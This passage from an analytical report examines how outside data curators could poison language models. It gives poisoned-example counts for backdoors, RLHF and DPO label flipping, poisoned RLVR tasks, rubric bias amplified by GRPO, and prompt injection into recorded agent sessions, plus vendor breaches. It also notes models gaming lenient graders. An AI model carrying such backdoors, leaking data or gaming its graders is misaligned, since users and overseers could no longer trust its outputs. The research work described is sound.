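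The team got a similar result with the English-to-German switch in a model of 6.9 billion weights. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. However, the attack required more poisoned examples in total when each training batch contained many of them. Training adjusts the weights once per batch, and the team suspects that the attack requires a certain number of separate adjustments. The backdoor did little harm elsewhere, and a poisoned model's accuracy on seven standard tests stayed within one percentage point of the original's.

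**Fine-tuning** gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the language switch. That attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. This is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. The number of poisoned examples needed also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. It ranged from 20 to 90 across the learning rates tested on the smallest dataset.

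**Clean training afterwards** weakened the backdoors. In the pretraining experiments, the language switch faded slowly, though faster at first than later. As it faded, the model got better at ignoring phrases that resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to find by accident. Clean fine-tuning was more effective. When all the poisoned examples came first, the attack success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean ones. Training directly against the behaviour worked even faster. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 German questions answered in English were enough to make the switch much less reliable.

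The figure of 250 may not apply to every attack or every model, though people often cite it as if it did. The backdoors made those 72 models produce gibberish, which is about the simplest behaviour a model can learn. The largest model had 13 billion weights, and the trend beyond that size is an extrapolation. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data and whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

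Later work suggests that the complexity of the implanted behaviour does matter. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, backdoors in agents that run computer commands nearly vanished when 0.01% or less of the training data was poisoned. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) needed a training file of about 60,000 examples to instil a secret loyalty, meaning a disposition to covertly advance someone's interests. The loyalty appeared in 70% to 77% of the relevant tests.

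### Does the number or the share matter?

For backdoors with a distinctive trigger, most of the evidence suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model of 4 billion weights to carry out software tasks and also to leak the user's credentials once the date reached a chosen year. Over 161 runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, but it often did with about 1,000 or more. That threshold is roughly ten times the one for switching GPT-3.5 Turbo into German, although the models and training methods also differed. Near the threshold, chance had a large effect. Four runs that differed only in their random starting point finished with almost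 the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

The clean data still mattered, because it kept the behaviour tied to the trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models misfired on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When there were more poisoned examples than clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. But Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, so their runs are weaker evidence about very large datasets than those of Souly and colleagues.

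Adding clean data can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model always to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. They kept only the numbers, so the data contained no German. The attack relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another copy of itself through apparently unrelated data. A fresh copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. A copy trained on those lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists for other users answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared, and never otherwise. A test without subliminal learning, using old-fashioned bird names, gave a similar result.

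Their explanation is close to the toy model above. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German, and it tends to credit the task. Ordinary lists show the task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. With some of the letters changed, their formula for the strength of the effect is:

*L = 1 ÷ (1 + h/P + h/(a + qN))*

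P is the number of poisoned examples and N the number of clean ones. The similarity q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match, while the constants a and h set how hard it is for training to credit the task and the name, respectively. The number of poisoned examples determines the maximum value of L, and matching clean data brings L closer to that maximum. Clarke and colleagues give an example with a = 50 and h = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 well-matched clean examples raises it to 76%. With only 500 poisoned examples, L can't exceed 25%, however much clean data is added.

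The formula can't explain why enough poisoned examples sometimes work without any clean data, as they did with one of the two language models tested. Both models were small, and nobody has yet checked whether the effect occurs in pretraining.

Attacks meant to change a model's attitude everywhere seem to depend more on the share of data poisoned than on the number of poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples shifted a model's attitude as much as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, which is 40% in both cases. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study of preference data in which a backdoor meant to work on any harmful request failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned.

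The gradient argument can reconcile these results. Once there are enough examples relevant to a behaviour for the model to learn from, the attack's success probably depends on the share of them that are poisoned. If a trigger appears only in the poisoned examples, that share is 100% however large the dataset grows, so only their number seems to matter. If the attacker wants the model to admire something in every conversation, much of the clean data is relevant, and adding more dilutes the attack. The Llama experiment by Souly and colleagues fits this account. They varied the amount of harmless data but always included exactly as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, so the directly competing examples never outnumbered the poisoned ones.

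This inference is tentative. Draganov and colleagues report the contrast with Souly's result but don't explain it. Their poisoned examples never mention the thing the model comes to admire, so it isn't obvious which clean examples compete with them. Also, in the mathematical model of *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), raising the poisoned share can strengthen or weaken the link to the trigger, depending on how prominent the trigger was in training.

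The doctor's 300 answers fall between the 50 to 90 examples that switched a model's language and the 750 or more that taught an agent to leak credentials, but none of these experiments tested a slight lean in medical advice. In her original scheme, her answers also compete with everything else the developer has collected about hay fever in older people, which could easily outweigh them. The delayed version avoids most of that competition because hardly anyone else has written about the once-weekly tablet.

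## How does outsourcing curation widen the exposure, and what has gone wrong so far?

Whether the doctor gets to write her 300 answers depends on the companies that recruit outside curators and check their work. These companies have grown very quickly, and two of the largest have had embarrassing failures. As of December 2026, though, there is no publicly confirmed case of a data vendor's worker poisoning a leading developer's model.

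### Who the outside curators are

Expert networks supply professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and bankers, who write and grade answers in their own fields. The best known is Mercor, which three 19-year-olds started in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies. It moved into training data because AI developers kept asking for experts. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (CNA, *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round*, 2026). Brendan Foody, one of the founders, said Mercor had more than 100 customers and gross sales of $250 million in the latest month, a rate of $3 billion a year (NDTV, *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*, 2026).

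Most of that money comes from AI developers. Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese article relaying figures from the news site The Information. Companies that build general-purpose models provided about 91% of that revenue, and Mercor paid roughly two thirds of the total to its contractors.

Figures for the workforce come mainly from the vendors. Mercor says that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and its rival Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, according to Dzieza (2026). Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for the feature, *你可能會是下個目標*, which The Verge and New York Magazine first published in English. If Mercor's weekly figure held for the whole half-year, its payments would average about $525 a week per person. One advert offered $45 an hour, and at that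 rate $525 is less than 12 hours' work, so many of these people probably work part-time or in short bursts.

Annotation firms do similar work in larger volumes, such as tagging videos or rating short answers. Scale AI is the most valuable, at about $29 billion when Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. It recruits through platforms called Remotasks and Outlier. The two kinds of company overlap. Mercor employs lawyers and bankers, but it also had about 5,000 people on a single project for Meta, tagging what appeared in Instagram videos for $21 an hour.

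Other companies sell tasks for reinforcement learning, along with the simulated software in which a model attempts them. Mercor bought one of these companies, Deeptune, in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Mercor also has its own experts build imaginary workplaces. In one type of project, a team of professionals plays the staff of an invented company and produces a hundred or more emails, slides and forecasts. A second team then writes problems set in that company and a rubric, which is a checklist for marking the model's attempts.

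Makers of synthetic data use one AI model to write training examples for another. Background checks can't screen a model, and its behavior comes from data that someone else curated. Publishers of open datasets, many of them academics or volunteers, give their data away. A developer that downloads a dataset usually has no contract with its makers and may not know whose earlier work they reused, so the developer can inherit problems like those Li and colleagues traced from one dataset to another.

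### More people who can change the data

The simplest effect of outsourcing is that more people contribute. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of 5,000 contractors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hostile, independently of the others. Then:

*chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 39%*

The same made-up rate gives very different results for workforces of different sizes.

| People who can contribute data | Chance that at least one is hostile |
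|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% |
| 500 | 4.9% |
| 5,000 | 39% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

Nobody knows the true rate, so the table relies on a guess. At 1 in 100,000, the chance that a group of 5,000 people includes at least one hostile worker falls to about 5%. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because hostile workers might help one another get hired. If they came in groups, the chance of having any would be lower for the same average rate, but a developer that had any would probably have several.

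To do damage, a hostile contractor still needs to get onto a project on the right subject and stay on it long enough. The tasks on one Mercor project took several hours each. At three hours apiece, 300 answers would take the doctor 900 hours, or more than five months of full-time work. These projects often end without warning, and one worker's first project stopped two days after she joined. Short tasks, such as choosing the better of two answers, would let one person contribute far more items, though each item would give her less control over what the model learns.

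### Weak checks on identity and motive

Vendors differ a lot in how they vet people. Mercor requires a background check, uses an AI program to interview applicants, and has workers install software that monitors their computers. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes how such interview programs assess applicants' technical answers and even their speech patterns, while applicants trade advice online about getting through. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. Such selectivity may keep out people who can't do the job, but the hay-fever doctor can do it very well, and she would pass the interview and the background check under her own name.

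A former Remotasks manager told Inc. magazine that the company didn't verify the degrees that clients asked for. Some spammers whom Scale removed came back by using a VPN, which hides where a connection comes from.

Criminal cases outside the data industry show that a determined applicant can get past stricter checks. In July 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean software engineer for its internal AI team. He had used a stolen American identity and passed four video interviews and a background check. KnowBe4 caught him when he began loading malicious software onto his work laptop. In June 2025 the US Justice Department said North Korean workers using stolen or false identities had obtained remote jobs at more than 100 American companies. Some had gained access to sensitive data, including export-controlled files at a defence contractor that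 develops AI-powered equipment.

The workers were mainly earning wages for the North Korean government, and neither account mentions training data. These cases are relevant because data vendors also hire remote workers, in much larger numbers and for much shorter periods. A vendor that spends less than an ordinary employer on checking each person would probably miss the same deception.

### Subcontractors and hidden clients

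A contractor may be several steps away from the developer. One worker Dzieza interviewed answered an advert from a recruiter called Crossing Hurdles, which sent her to Mercor. Mercor put her on a project for a company that managers called only "the client". Other workers then reviewed her answers. Each step adds people who can change the data, and a developer that deals only with the vendor may not know who they are. The contracts are private, so it is unclear how much developers can find out.

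Secrecy about the client is standard across the industry. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI to Do Human Jobs* (2026) likewise describes Mercor's recruits as not knowing whose AI they train. This gives developers some protection, because an attacker who wants to change a particular company's model can't be sure she is working on it and can't easily arrange a transfer. But code names don't always hide the client, and the people tagging Instagram videos knew they were working for Meta. The doctor who wants patients to take tablet A hardly needs to know the client, since any popular model would do.

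### One vendor, many developers

Foody says that Mercor has produced tests and training data for all the frontier labs, which develop the most advanced models. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and is seeking the labs' Chinese competitors as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* (2026).

A worker who moves between a vendor's projects could contribute to several rival models in a year. Vendors make much of this data to order, so the worker would usually have to repeat the tampering for each client. The exposure is greater if a vendor sells the same dataset to more than one client, or if an attacker gets into the systems where it keeps all its clients' data.

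A shared vendor also holds several companies' methods, including their rules for selecting examples and instructions for labelling them. An attacker who had a reviewer's instructions could write items that met every requirement. Some of this guidance has already leaked. In October 2026 the news site 404 Media described internal instructions for contractors who work on OpenAI's models. According to People Matters' *OpenAI fires contractors for using AI to train AI models* (2026), the instructions listed repetitive phrasing and unusual punctuation as signs of AI use for reviewers to look for. That list is more useful to a worker hiding AI use than to the doctor, who writes her own answers, but guidance on medical accuracy or balance would help her.

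### Buyers who can't judge the work

A developer hires a specialist for knowledge that its own staff lack, so they will find her answers hard to check. It can pay a second doctor to review them, but he may well come from the same vendor and face the same time limits. Workers told Dzieza that target times usually shrank as projects went on, in one case from eight hours per task to three and a half. A communications expert who spoke to bianet had a similar experience, and her client withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The first doctor's answers are safe and clearly written, and a reviewer with ten minutes would probably check only that. With an hour, he might look up the evidence on both tablets.

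The same pressure leads honest workers to deceive their employers. The person whose target fell to three and a half hours switched off the monitoring software, asked chatbots for help, and then asked another chatbot to make the result sound more human. Vendors strictly forbid using chatbots this way because they are selling human expertise. She did not want to harm the model, but she got around both the monitoring and the reviewers' main test for fake work with tools anyone can use.

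### Spam at Scale AI

In June 2025, Inc. published an investigation, based on internal Scale AI documents, into Bulba Experts, a programme in which specialists were supposed to help train Google's models between March 2023 and April 2024. Landymore (2025) summarises the findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into …*. Contributors flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT, and former contractors said many were paid for it. A former manager of the review queue recalled that Scale once assigned 800 spammers to a single team, and said there weren't enough people to track them all down.

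To address the problem, Scale advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a program that guesses whether a chatbot wrote a text. In internal memos, it also called for refusing or removing contributors from particular countries, including Kenya and Venezuela. A Scale spokesperson said that Inc.'s story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had clear safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers.

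Both accounts could be largely true, because the documents and former staff describe what workers submitted, while Scale's answer concerns what it delivered. Without the delivered data, nobody outside the companies can tell how much spam got through, and Landymore's suggestion that the spam might explain errors in Google's search summaries is only a guess. The case is good evidence that unqualified people got access to work meant for experts and that reviewers struggled to keep up. It is much weaker evidence about poisoning, because the spammers wanted money and didn't care what the model learned, and because gibberish is easier to spot than a well-argued answer with a slight bias.

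OpenAI had a milder version of the problem in 2026. 404 Media reported that OpenAI had removed several contractors from its training projects for using AI tools on work that called for human judgement. Some of them had been reviewing real ChatGPT conversations, for up to $50 an hour. OpenAI also banned AI-detection programs on these projects because it considered them unreliable, so reviewers had to rely on their own reading. Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI companies, said it monitors its workers and removes those who break the same rule. Developers and vendors do catch some people, but we can't tell from these removals what share they catch.

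### Open files at Scale AI

Later in June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale had left confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through 'Incredibly Janky' Document Practices*, adds that some of the files were editable.

The editable files are more worrying for a developer than the read-only ones, because an outsider could have used them to corrupt training data as well as to see confidential material. If an outsider changes an instruction such as "prefer the answer that names a specific medicine", everyone who follows it may produce slightly different data. Checking the workers' identities would reveal nothing wrong, because they would all be acting in good faith. There are no reports that anyone made such a change, or that the editable files included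 labelling instructions.

### The Mercor breach

The largest incident so far began with Trivy, a widely used security scanner that had no direct connection to training data. A hacking group called TeamPCP compromised the scanner and used it to obtain the login details of someone who maintained LiteLLM, a free code library that connects applications to AI services. On 27 March 2026 the group used those details to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). They were available for about 40 minutes. Any computer that installed and ran one could send the attackers its passwords and access keys, including keys for cloud storage and databases.

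Mercor said that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. It also said that it had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside specialists were investigating (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup … confirms major data breach*). Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples, which appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

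TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), published on 6 April, reports that Mercor had confirmed that the LiteLLM attack affected it, but not the gang's four-terabyte figure or the full extent of the exposure. Some articles describe the whole four terabytes as an established loss. Mercor later acknowledged in a public notice that the breach had compromised sensitive personal data of its clients and customers, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* (2026).

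Mercor's three best-known customers responded differently. A Meta spokesman confirmed that Meta had paused its work with Mercor and was investigating, according to Bindley (2026), in *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*. Meta had still not resumed work in July. OpenAI kept its projects going while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data. Anthropic declined to comment. Contractors had filed at least seven class-action lawsuits by late April, and Mercor said it strongly disputed their claims.

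The developers were worried mainly about secrets. The Next Web pointed out that because Mercor worked for several of them, a single theft could have exposed the selection criteria, labelling rules and training strategies of competing companies. *Explained: The Mercor Hack* (2026), an article by the security firm Halborn, argues that knowing how OpenAI collects training data could also help an attacker poison it. That is a reasonable inference, but Halborn doesn't point to anyone who has done so.

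None of these accounts suggests that the intruders altered any training data, though they may have been able to. A stolen database key often lets its holder write as well as read, depending on its permissions. An attacker who could write to a vendor's database would not need to get hired or produce 300 answers by hand. It isn't public whether the keys stolen from Mercor gave write access.

The breach did Mercor little lasting commercial damage. Its valuation doubled between October 2025 and November 2026, even with Meta's work on hold. Developers evidently still need outside experts, and at least one was willing to keep buying from Mercor while investigating the breach.

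### Has a vendor's worker ever poisoned a leading model?

The vendor incidents involved careless or dishonest workers, badly protected files and stolen data. No one has shown that a worker deliberately changed a model's behaviour in any of these incidents.

The lack of reports is some evidence that crude attacks are rare or unsuccessful, since a model that produced gibberish after a certain phrase would probably attract attention sooner or later. It is little evidence about careful, targeted tampering, which might never come to light. If a developer noticed that its model leaned towards tablet A, it would probably suspect an honest mistake, correct the data and move on. A company that found proof of sabotage might also prefer to keep quiet.

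### Deliberate interference by other people

Some deliberate attempts to interfere with AI training are better documented, but hired curators weren't behind them. The one most often described as a success involves DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek used those repositories in training, and that the text let users bypass the model's safety restrictions. They present this as proof that such attacks are already happening outside the laboratory.

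The evidence for the training part of that story is thin. Banerjee and Aarne rely on an article that Pliny co-wrote, and DeepSeek hasn't published R1's training data, so outsiders can't check whether the text was in it. DeepSeek's chat service can search the web, so the model could instead have found the repository during a conversation and followed the text then. That would be prompt injection, which would stop working once the page was gone.

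It is not yet known whether R1 learned the planted text in training or retrieved it live, but an experiment could find out. DeepSeek has released R1's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model without an internet connection. If the planted wording still bypassed the restrictions, live retrieval couldn't be the cause. The tester would also have to try the wording on a similar model trained before the text went online, in case it works on most models.

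Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse in general, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Poison Fountain, the 2026 campaign that feeds faulty text and code to AI crawlers, is an attempt at sabotage rather than subversion, and its supporters advertise it openly. It belongs to a wider protest movement that includes artists who alter their pictures with a tool called Nightshade before posting them, so that AI models have trouble learning from them. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini to make them useless* (2026), large commercial models are probably not easy victims, because their developers filter and review so much. The specialised systems of hospitals and banks are more attractive targets, it argues, since many use narrower datasets and fewer checks.

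Some of this material reaches Common Crawl, as Zhang and colleagues found, but its effect on any released model remains unknown.

The third case involved an insider. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that an intern had maliciously interfered with the training of models in one of its research projects. It had dismissed him that August. The company said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected, and it rejected online claims that the sabotage had involved more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

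According to ByteDance, the intern disrupted the training process, which is different from supplying poisoned data. He also had access that an outside contractor would rarely get. His is the clearest confirmed case among these incidents of an insider deliberately damaging a company's training work, and ByteDance had recruited him directly. A developer that stopped using vendors would have fewer people to worry about but would still have to trust its own staff and interns.

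## What could a hired expert alter in each kind of task?

The changes a hired expert can make to a model depend on what the vendor asks her to produce. The hay-fever doctor writes answers, but the vendor could instead ask her to compare two answers, set problems, write a marking checklist, record herself using software or write test questions. Each kind of work enters training differently, and some kinds give her much more control than others.

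### Written answers

The worker submits a question and an answer, and supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to produce her answer, which gives her the most direct control a contributor can have. Models learn simple behaviours from few examples, as the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo showed.

A hired expert could also try to make the model leak training data, without changing its advice. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (September 2026) tested whether one contributor could make a finished model reveal what other contributors had written. Their attacker submitted normal questions and answers, along with reversed exchanges, in which a user asks for a question on a topic and the reply is one of the attacker's own questions. The reversed exchanges contain nothing false or harmful, but they teach the model to answer such requests with questions from its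 training data, including other contributors'.

The attacker then needs only the ability to chat with the finished model. Furukawa and Oprea asked the model for questions on about 400 topics and collected roughly 40,000 replies. After training on 50 poisoned examples and 5,040 clean ones, a 14-billion-parameter model reproduced 8.84% of the other contributors' questions (about 450) almost word for word, compared with 2.38% (about 120) without the poison. With 100 poisoned examples, the rate rose for all four models on both datasets, although in one case only from 1.19% to 1.28%. Performance on ordinary tasks changed little.

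The "private" questions were public mathematics and coding problems. If doctors had based their questions on real patients, the same leak would be much more serious. The researchers counted matches by comparing the replies with the original questions. A real attacker wouldn't have the originals, and so would have trouble telling genuine questions from invented ones. In their main experiments, the researchers trained the model on the questions as well as the answers. Training on the answers alone reduced the leakage, though poisoning still increased it in most cases.

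### Comparisons between answers

In the classic way of using preference data, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the workers' choices train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score. The language model then practises producing answers that score well. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

*chance that answer 1 beats answer 2 = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))*

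Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible:

*loss on one comparison = −log(chance that the formula gives to the recorded winner)*

A flipped label pulls the scores in the wrong direction, and the pull is strongest where the reward model is most confident. The pull on the gap between the scores equals 1 minus the probability the model gives to the recorded winner. If the better answer leads by 2 points, a correct label has a pull of 0.12 and a flipped label has a pull of 0.88, about seven times as much.

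Suppose the data contains 100 comparisons in which one answer recommends tablet A to an older patient and the other recommends tablet B. Honest curators would choose each tablet 50 times, and the scores would end up equal. The doctor judges 40 of the pairs and chooses A every time, whereas an honest doctor would have chosen it 20 times. Her 20 changed labels raise A's wins from 50 to 70 of the 100 comparisons. The scores settle where the formula gives A a 70% chance, which is a lead of 0.85 points.

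The next stage could exaggerate this lead. Developers usually penalise the language model for drifting from its starting point, and β sets the size of the penalty. If training reached its ideal end point, the result would be:

*odds of recommending A = starting odds × exp((r_A − r_B) ÷ β)*

With even starting odds and β = 1, the model would recommend A 70% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds would be about 4,800 to 1 in favor of A. Real training usually stops well short of that end point, so the formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

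Researchers have found this second stage difficult to poison. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an annotator who writes harmful requests containing a trigger and marks the more harmful reply as better. Flipping 0.5% of the comparisons, or about 210, cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer reply from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present, so it favoured the harmful reply more often than not. Its accuracy without the trigger stayed about the same. But to get the behaviour into the finished language model, the annotator had to mislabel about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 comparisons. The annotator can't choose what the language model writes during training, so there may be few harmful replies for the corrupted reward model to score highly. Attacks limited to one harmful subject needed less data.

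Many developers now skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO on 22 open models. They altered 3% of the comparisons so that the preferred answer mentioned a particular company or political subject whenever a trigger was present. Averaged over four such subjects, the frequency of mentions rose by 0.7 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost normally. Larger models weren't reliably safer. In one family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for one with 14 billion weights and 54 for one with 32 billion.

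Theory gives one reason why some targets cost more than others. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated how many comparisons an attacker would have to supply to make a simple model adopt a chosen way of behaving. For DPO with no other data, the answer is approximately:

*comparisons needed ≈ (λ ÷ 0.28) × (d − t)²*

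The distance d is how far the weights must move from the starting model, t is how far from the target the attacker will accept ending up, and λ is how firmly training holds the weights in place. When t is small, doubling d roughly quadruples the number of poisoned examples needed, so a slight lean takes far fewer than a complete reversal. Existing data can increase that number. Nika and colleagues also found that DPO resists poisoning better than the reward-model method when the target is far from the starting model.

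However, the attacker in the proofs is unrealistically well equipped, knowing the training method and the existing data and able to write a pair of answers that differs in exactly the required direction. The attacks also consist of effectively identical copies of one comparison, which a developer could easily remove as duplicates.

A hired judge can often only flip the labels on the pairs she receives, not write new ones, so *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) treats label flipping as a separate problem. This restriction may matter less than it seems, because according to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), an attacker who adds pairs may need a great many, while one who flips existing labels can succeed with a small, well-chosen set.

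Experiments confirm that it matters which examples a curator alters. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 comparisons. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, to find the pairs that taught the most about safety. They then flipped those pairs and measured how well a new reward model with 1 billion weights recognised safe answers.

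| Share flipped | Pairs flipped | Safety score, chosen pairs | Safety score, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| 0.5% | 510 | 83.1 | 93.2 |
| 1% | 1,020 | 79.7 | 91.9 |
| 2.5% | 2,550 | 78.1 | 92.0 |
| 5% | 5,100 | 71.8 | 92.8 |

When Shi and colleagues flipped chosen pairs, the score for ordinary chat stayed close to its original level. They didn't train a language model with the damaged reward models, so their results cover only reward model training, the stage that Rando and Tramèr had found easy to corrupt. Choosing the pairs also required the whole dataset and a reward model trained on it. A contractor who sees only 1,000 of the 102,000 comparisons can flip the most useful ones she sees, but she can't pick the best 510 from the full set.

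### Problems and graders

For reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the worker supplies problems, along with their correct answers or a program that checks them. In a widely used method, called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt with the others:

*push towards an attempt = (its reward − average reward) ÷ spread of the rewards*

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this method as essentially robust to preference poisoning because it uses no outside preference labels. That is correct about labels, but a hired expert who supplies the problems could still alter them.

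Guo, Shi and colleagues (April 2026) showed in *Backdoors in RLVR* that an attacker can poison a model through its training problems alone. They left the grader unchanged and added 200 poisoned tasks, about 2%, to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 tasks in mathematics, science or programming. Each poisoned task combined a legitimate problem with a harmful request, and its instructions led the model to stop early if it refused, leaving the problem unsolved. The model therefore earned the full reward if it complied and solved the problem, and nothing if it refused. The grader worked correctly but could not detect that it was also rewarding compliance with the harmful request.

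Across five models with 3 to 14 billion weights, the finished models complied with 60% to 76% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, compared with 9% to 25% for the original models. Their accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed within 1.5 points of the accuracy of models trained on clean data. As in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned items and hardly at all on dataset size.

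The attack has a practical weakness because each poisoned task contains a harmful request in plain view and the trigger is a long set of instructions, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge is easier to spot than a short one. They tested the attack only for bypassing safety training, and a doctor who wants the model to favour one good tablet over another has no harmful request to reward.

The doctor would have more influence if she wrote the grader. On questions without a checkable answer, developers may score attempts against a rubric, and GRPO can magnify a tiny bias in that rubric. Suppose the model makes eight equally good attempts at a hay-fever question, and half of them name tablet A. The doctor's rubric gives those four a score of 1 and the others 0.9. GRPO subtracts the average, 0.95, from each score and divides the result by the spread, 0.05, so the attempts that name A get a push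 of +1 and the rest get −1. The pushes would be the same if the rubric had given 1 and 0. The bias has less effect when the attempts differ in other ways, and versions of GRPO that skip the division don't magnify it.

Experiments confirm that models learn from a grader's mistakes, although none of them involved a hidden bias like the doctor's. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training a model of 4 billion weights against seven deliberately weakened graders while an exact grader scored it separately. The model exploited the lenient graders. In every run with a lenient grader, its true score ended below that of a model trained with the exact grader, and the difference was statistically significant in most of those runs. *Gaia2* (2026) reports an accidental case. An AI agent in training learned to insert increasingly complicated code into its output, which confused the language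 model judging it and led it to pass wrong answers. The developers fixed this by adding a check on style.

### Recorded agent sessions

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as clicking through websites or calling other programs. To train one, a developer can buy or collect recordings of a person or a stronger model completing a task. Each recording lists what was on the screen at every step and what the person or model did next. Fine-tuning teaches the new agent to copy those actions.

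In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) attacked this process at three points. Each time, they aimed to produce an agent that does its job but sends the user's private information to an outside server when a trigger appears.

A hired expert could poison the recordings they supply for training. The researchers started with 4,000 clean sessions from a simulated shop and added poisoned ones. With 40, the attack failed completely, and with 80 it worked 1% of the time. With 100 poisoned sessions, or 2.5%, a model with 7 billion weights leaked the information in 97% of tests. For web browsing, with a set of about 45,000 recorded steps, the attack began to work at 225 poisoned examples and succeeded 99% of the time at 454. The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as clean ones, because leaking the data didn't interfere with the tasks.

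In the web tests at a poison rate of 5%, triggers made of ordinary-looking text set off the behaviour in 98% of cases, while a string of random-looking codes did so in only 8%. A trigger that blends in can therefore be easier for the model to learn as well as harder for a reviewer to notice.

The attacker publishes a starting model that already has the backdoor, and a developer builds on it. The backdoor's leak survived the developer's own training on clean recordings. An expert who only supplies data can't do this.

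An attacker can poison the training data without touching the recordings by planting a hidden instruction, or prompt injection, in a web page or tool that the recording agent uses. The agent obeys it, and the harmful step goes into the training set as an example to copy. When researchers poisoned 5% of the shop sessions this way, the newly trained agent leaked data in every test where it met the same instruction. Without the poisoned training, the instruction worked 17% of the time. In the web tasks, the rates were 92% with the poisoned training and 41% without it.

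Through that third route, someone who writes one email or tool for an imaginary company built by Mercor's experts could affect every session recorded there, without recording any herself. However, Boisvert and colleagues tested the route with models rather than people recording the sessions, and a person would probably ignore an instruction to leak customer data.

### Benchmarks

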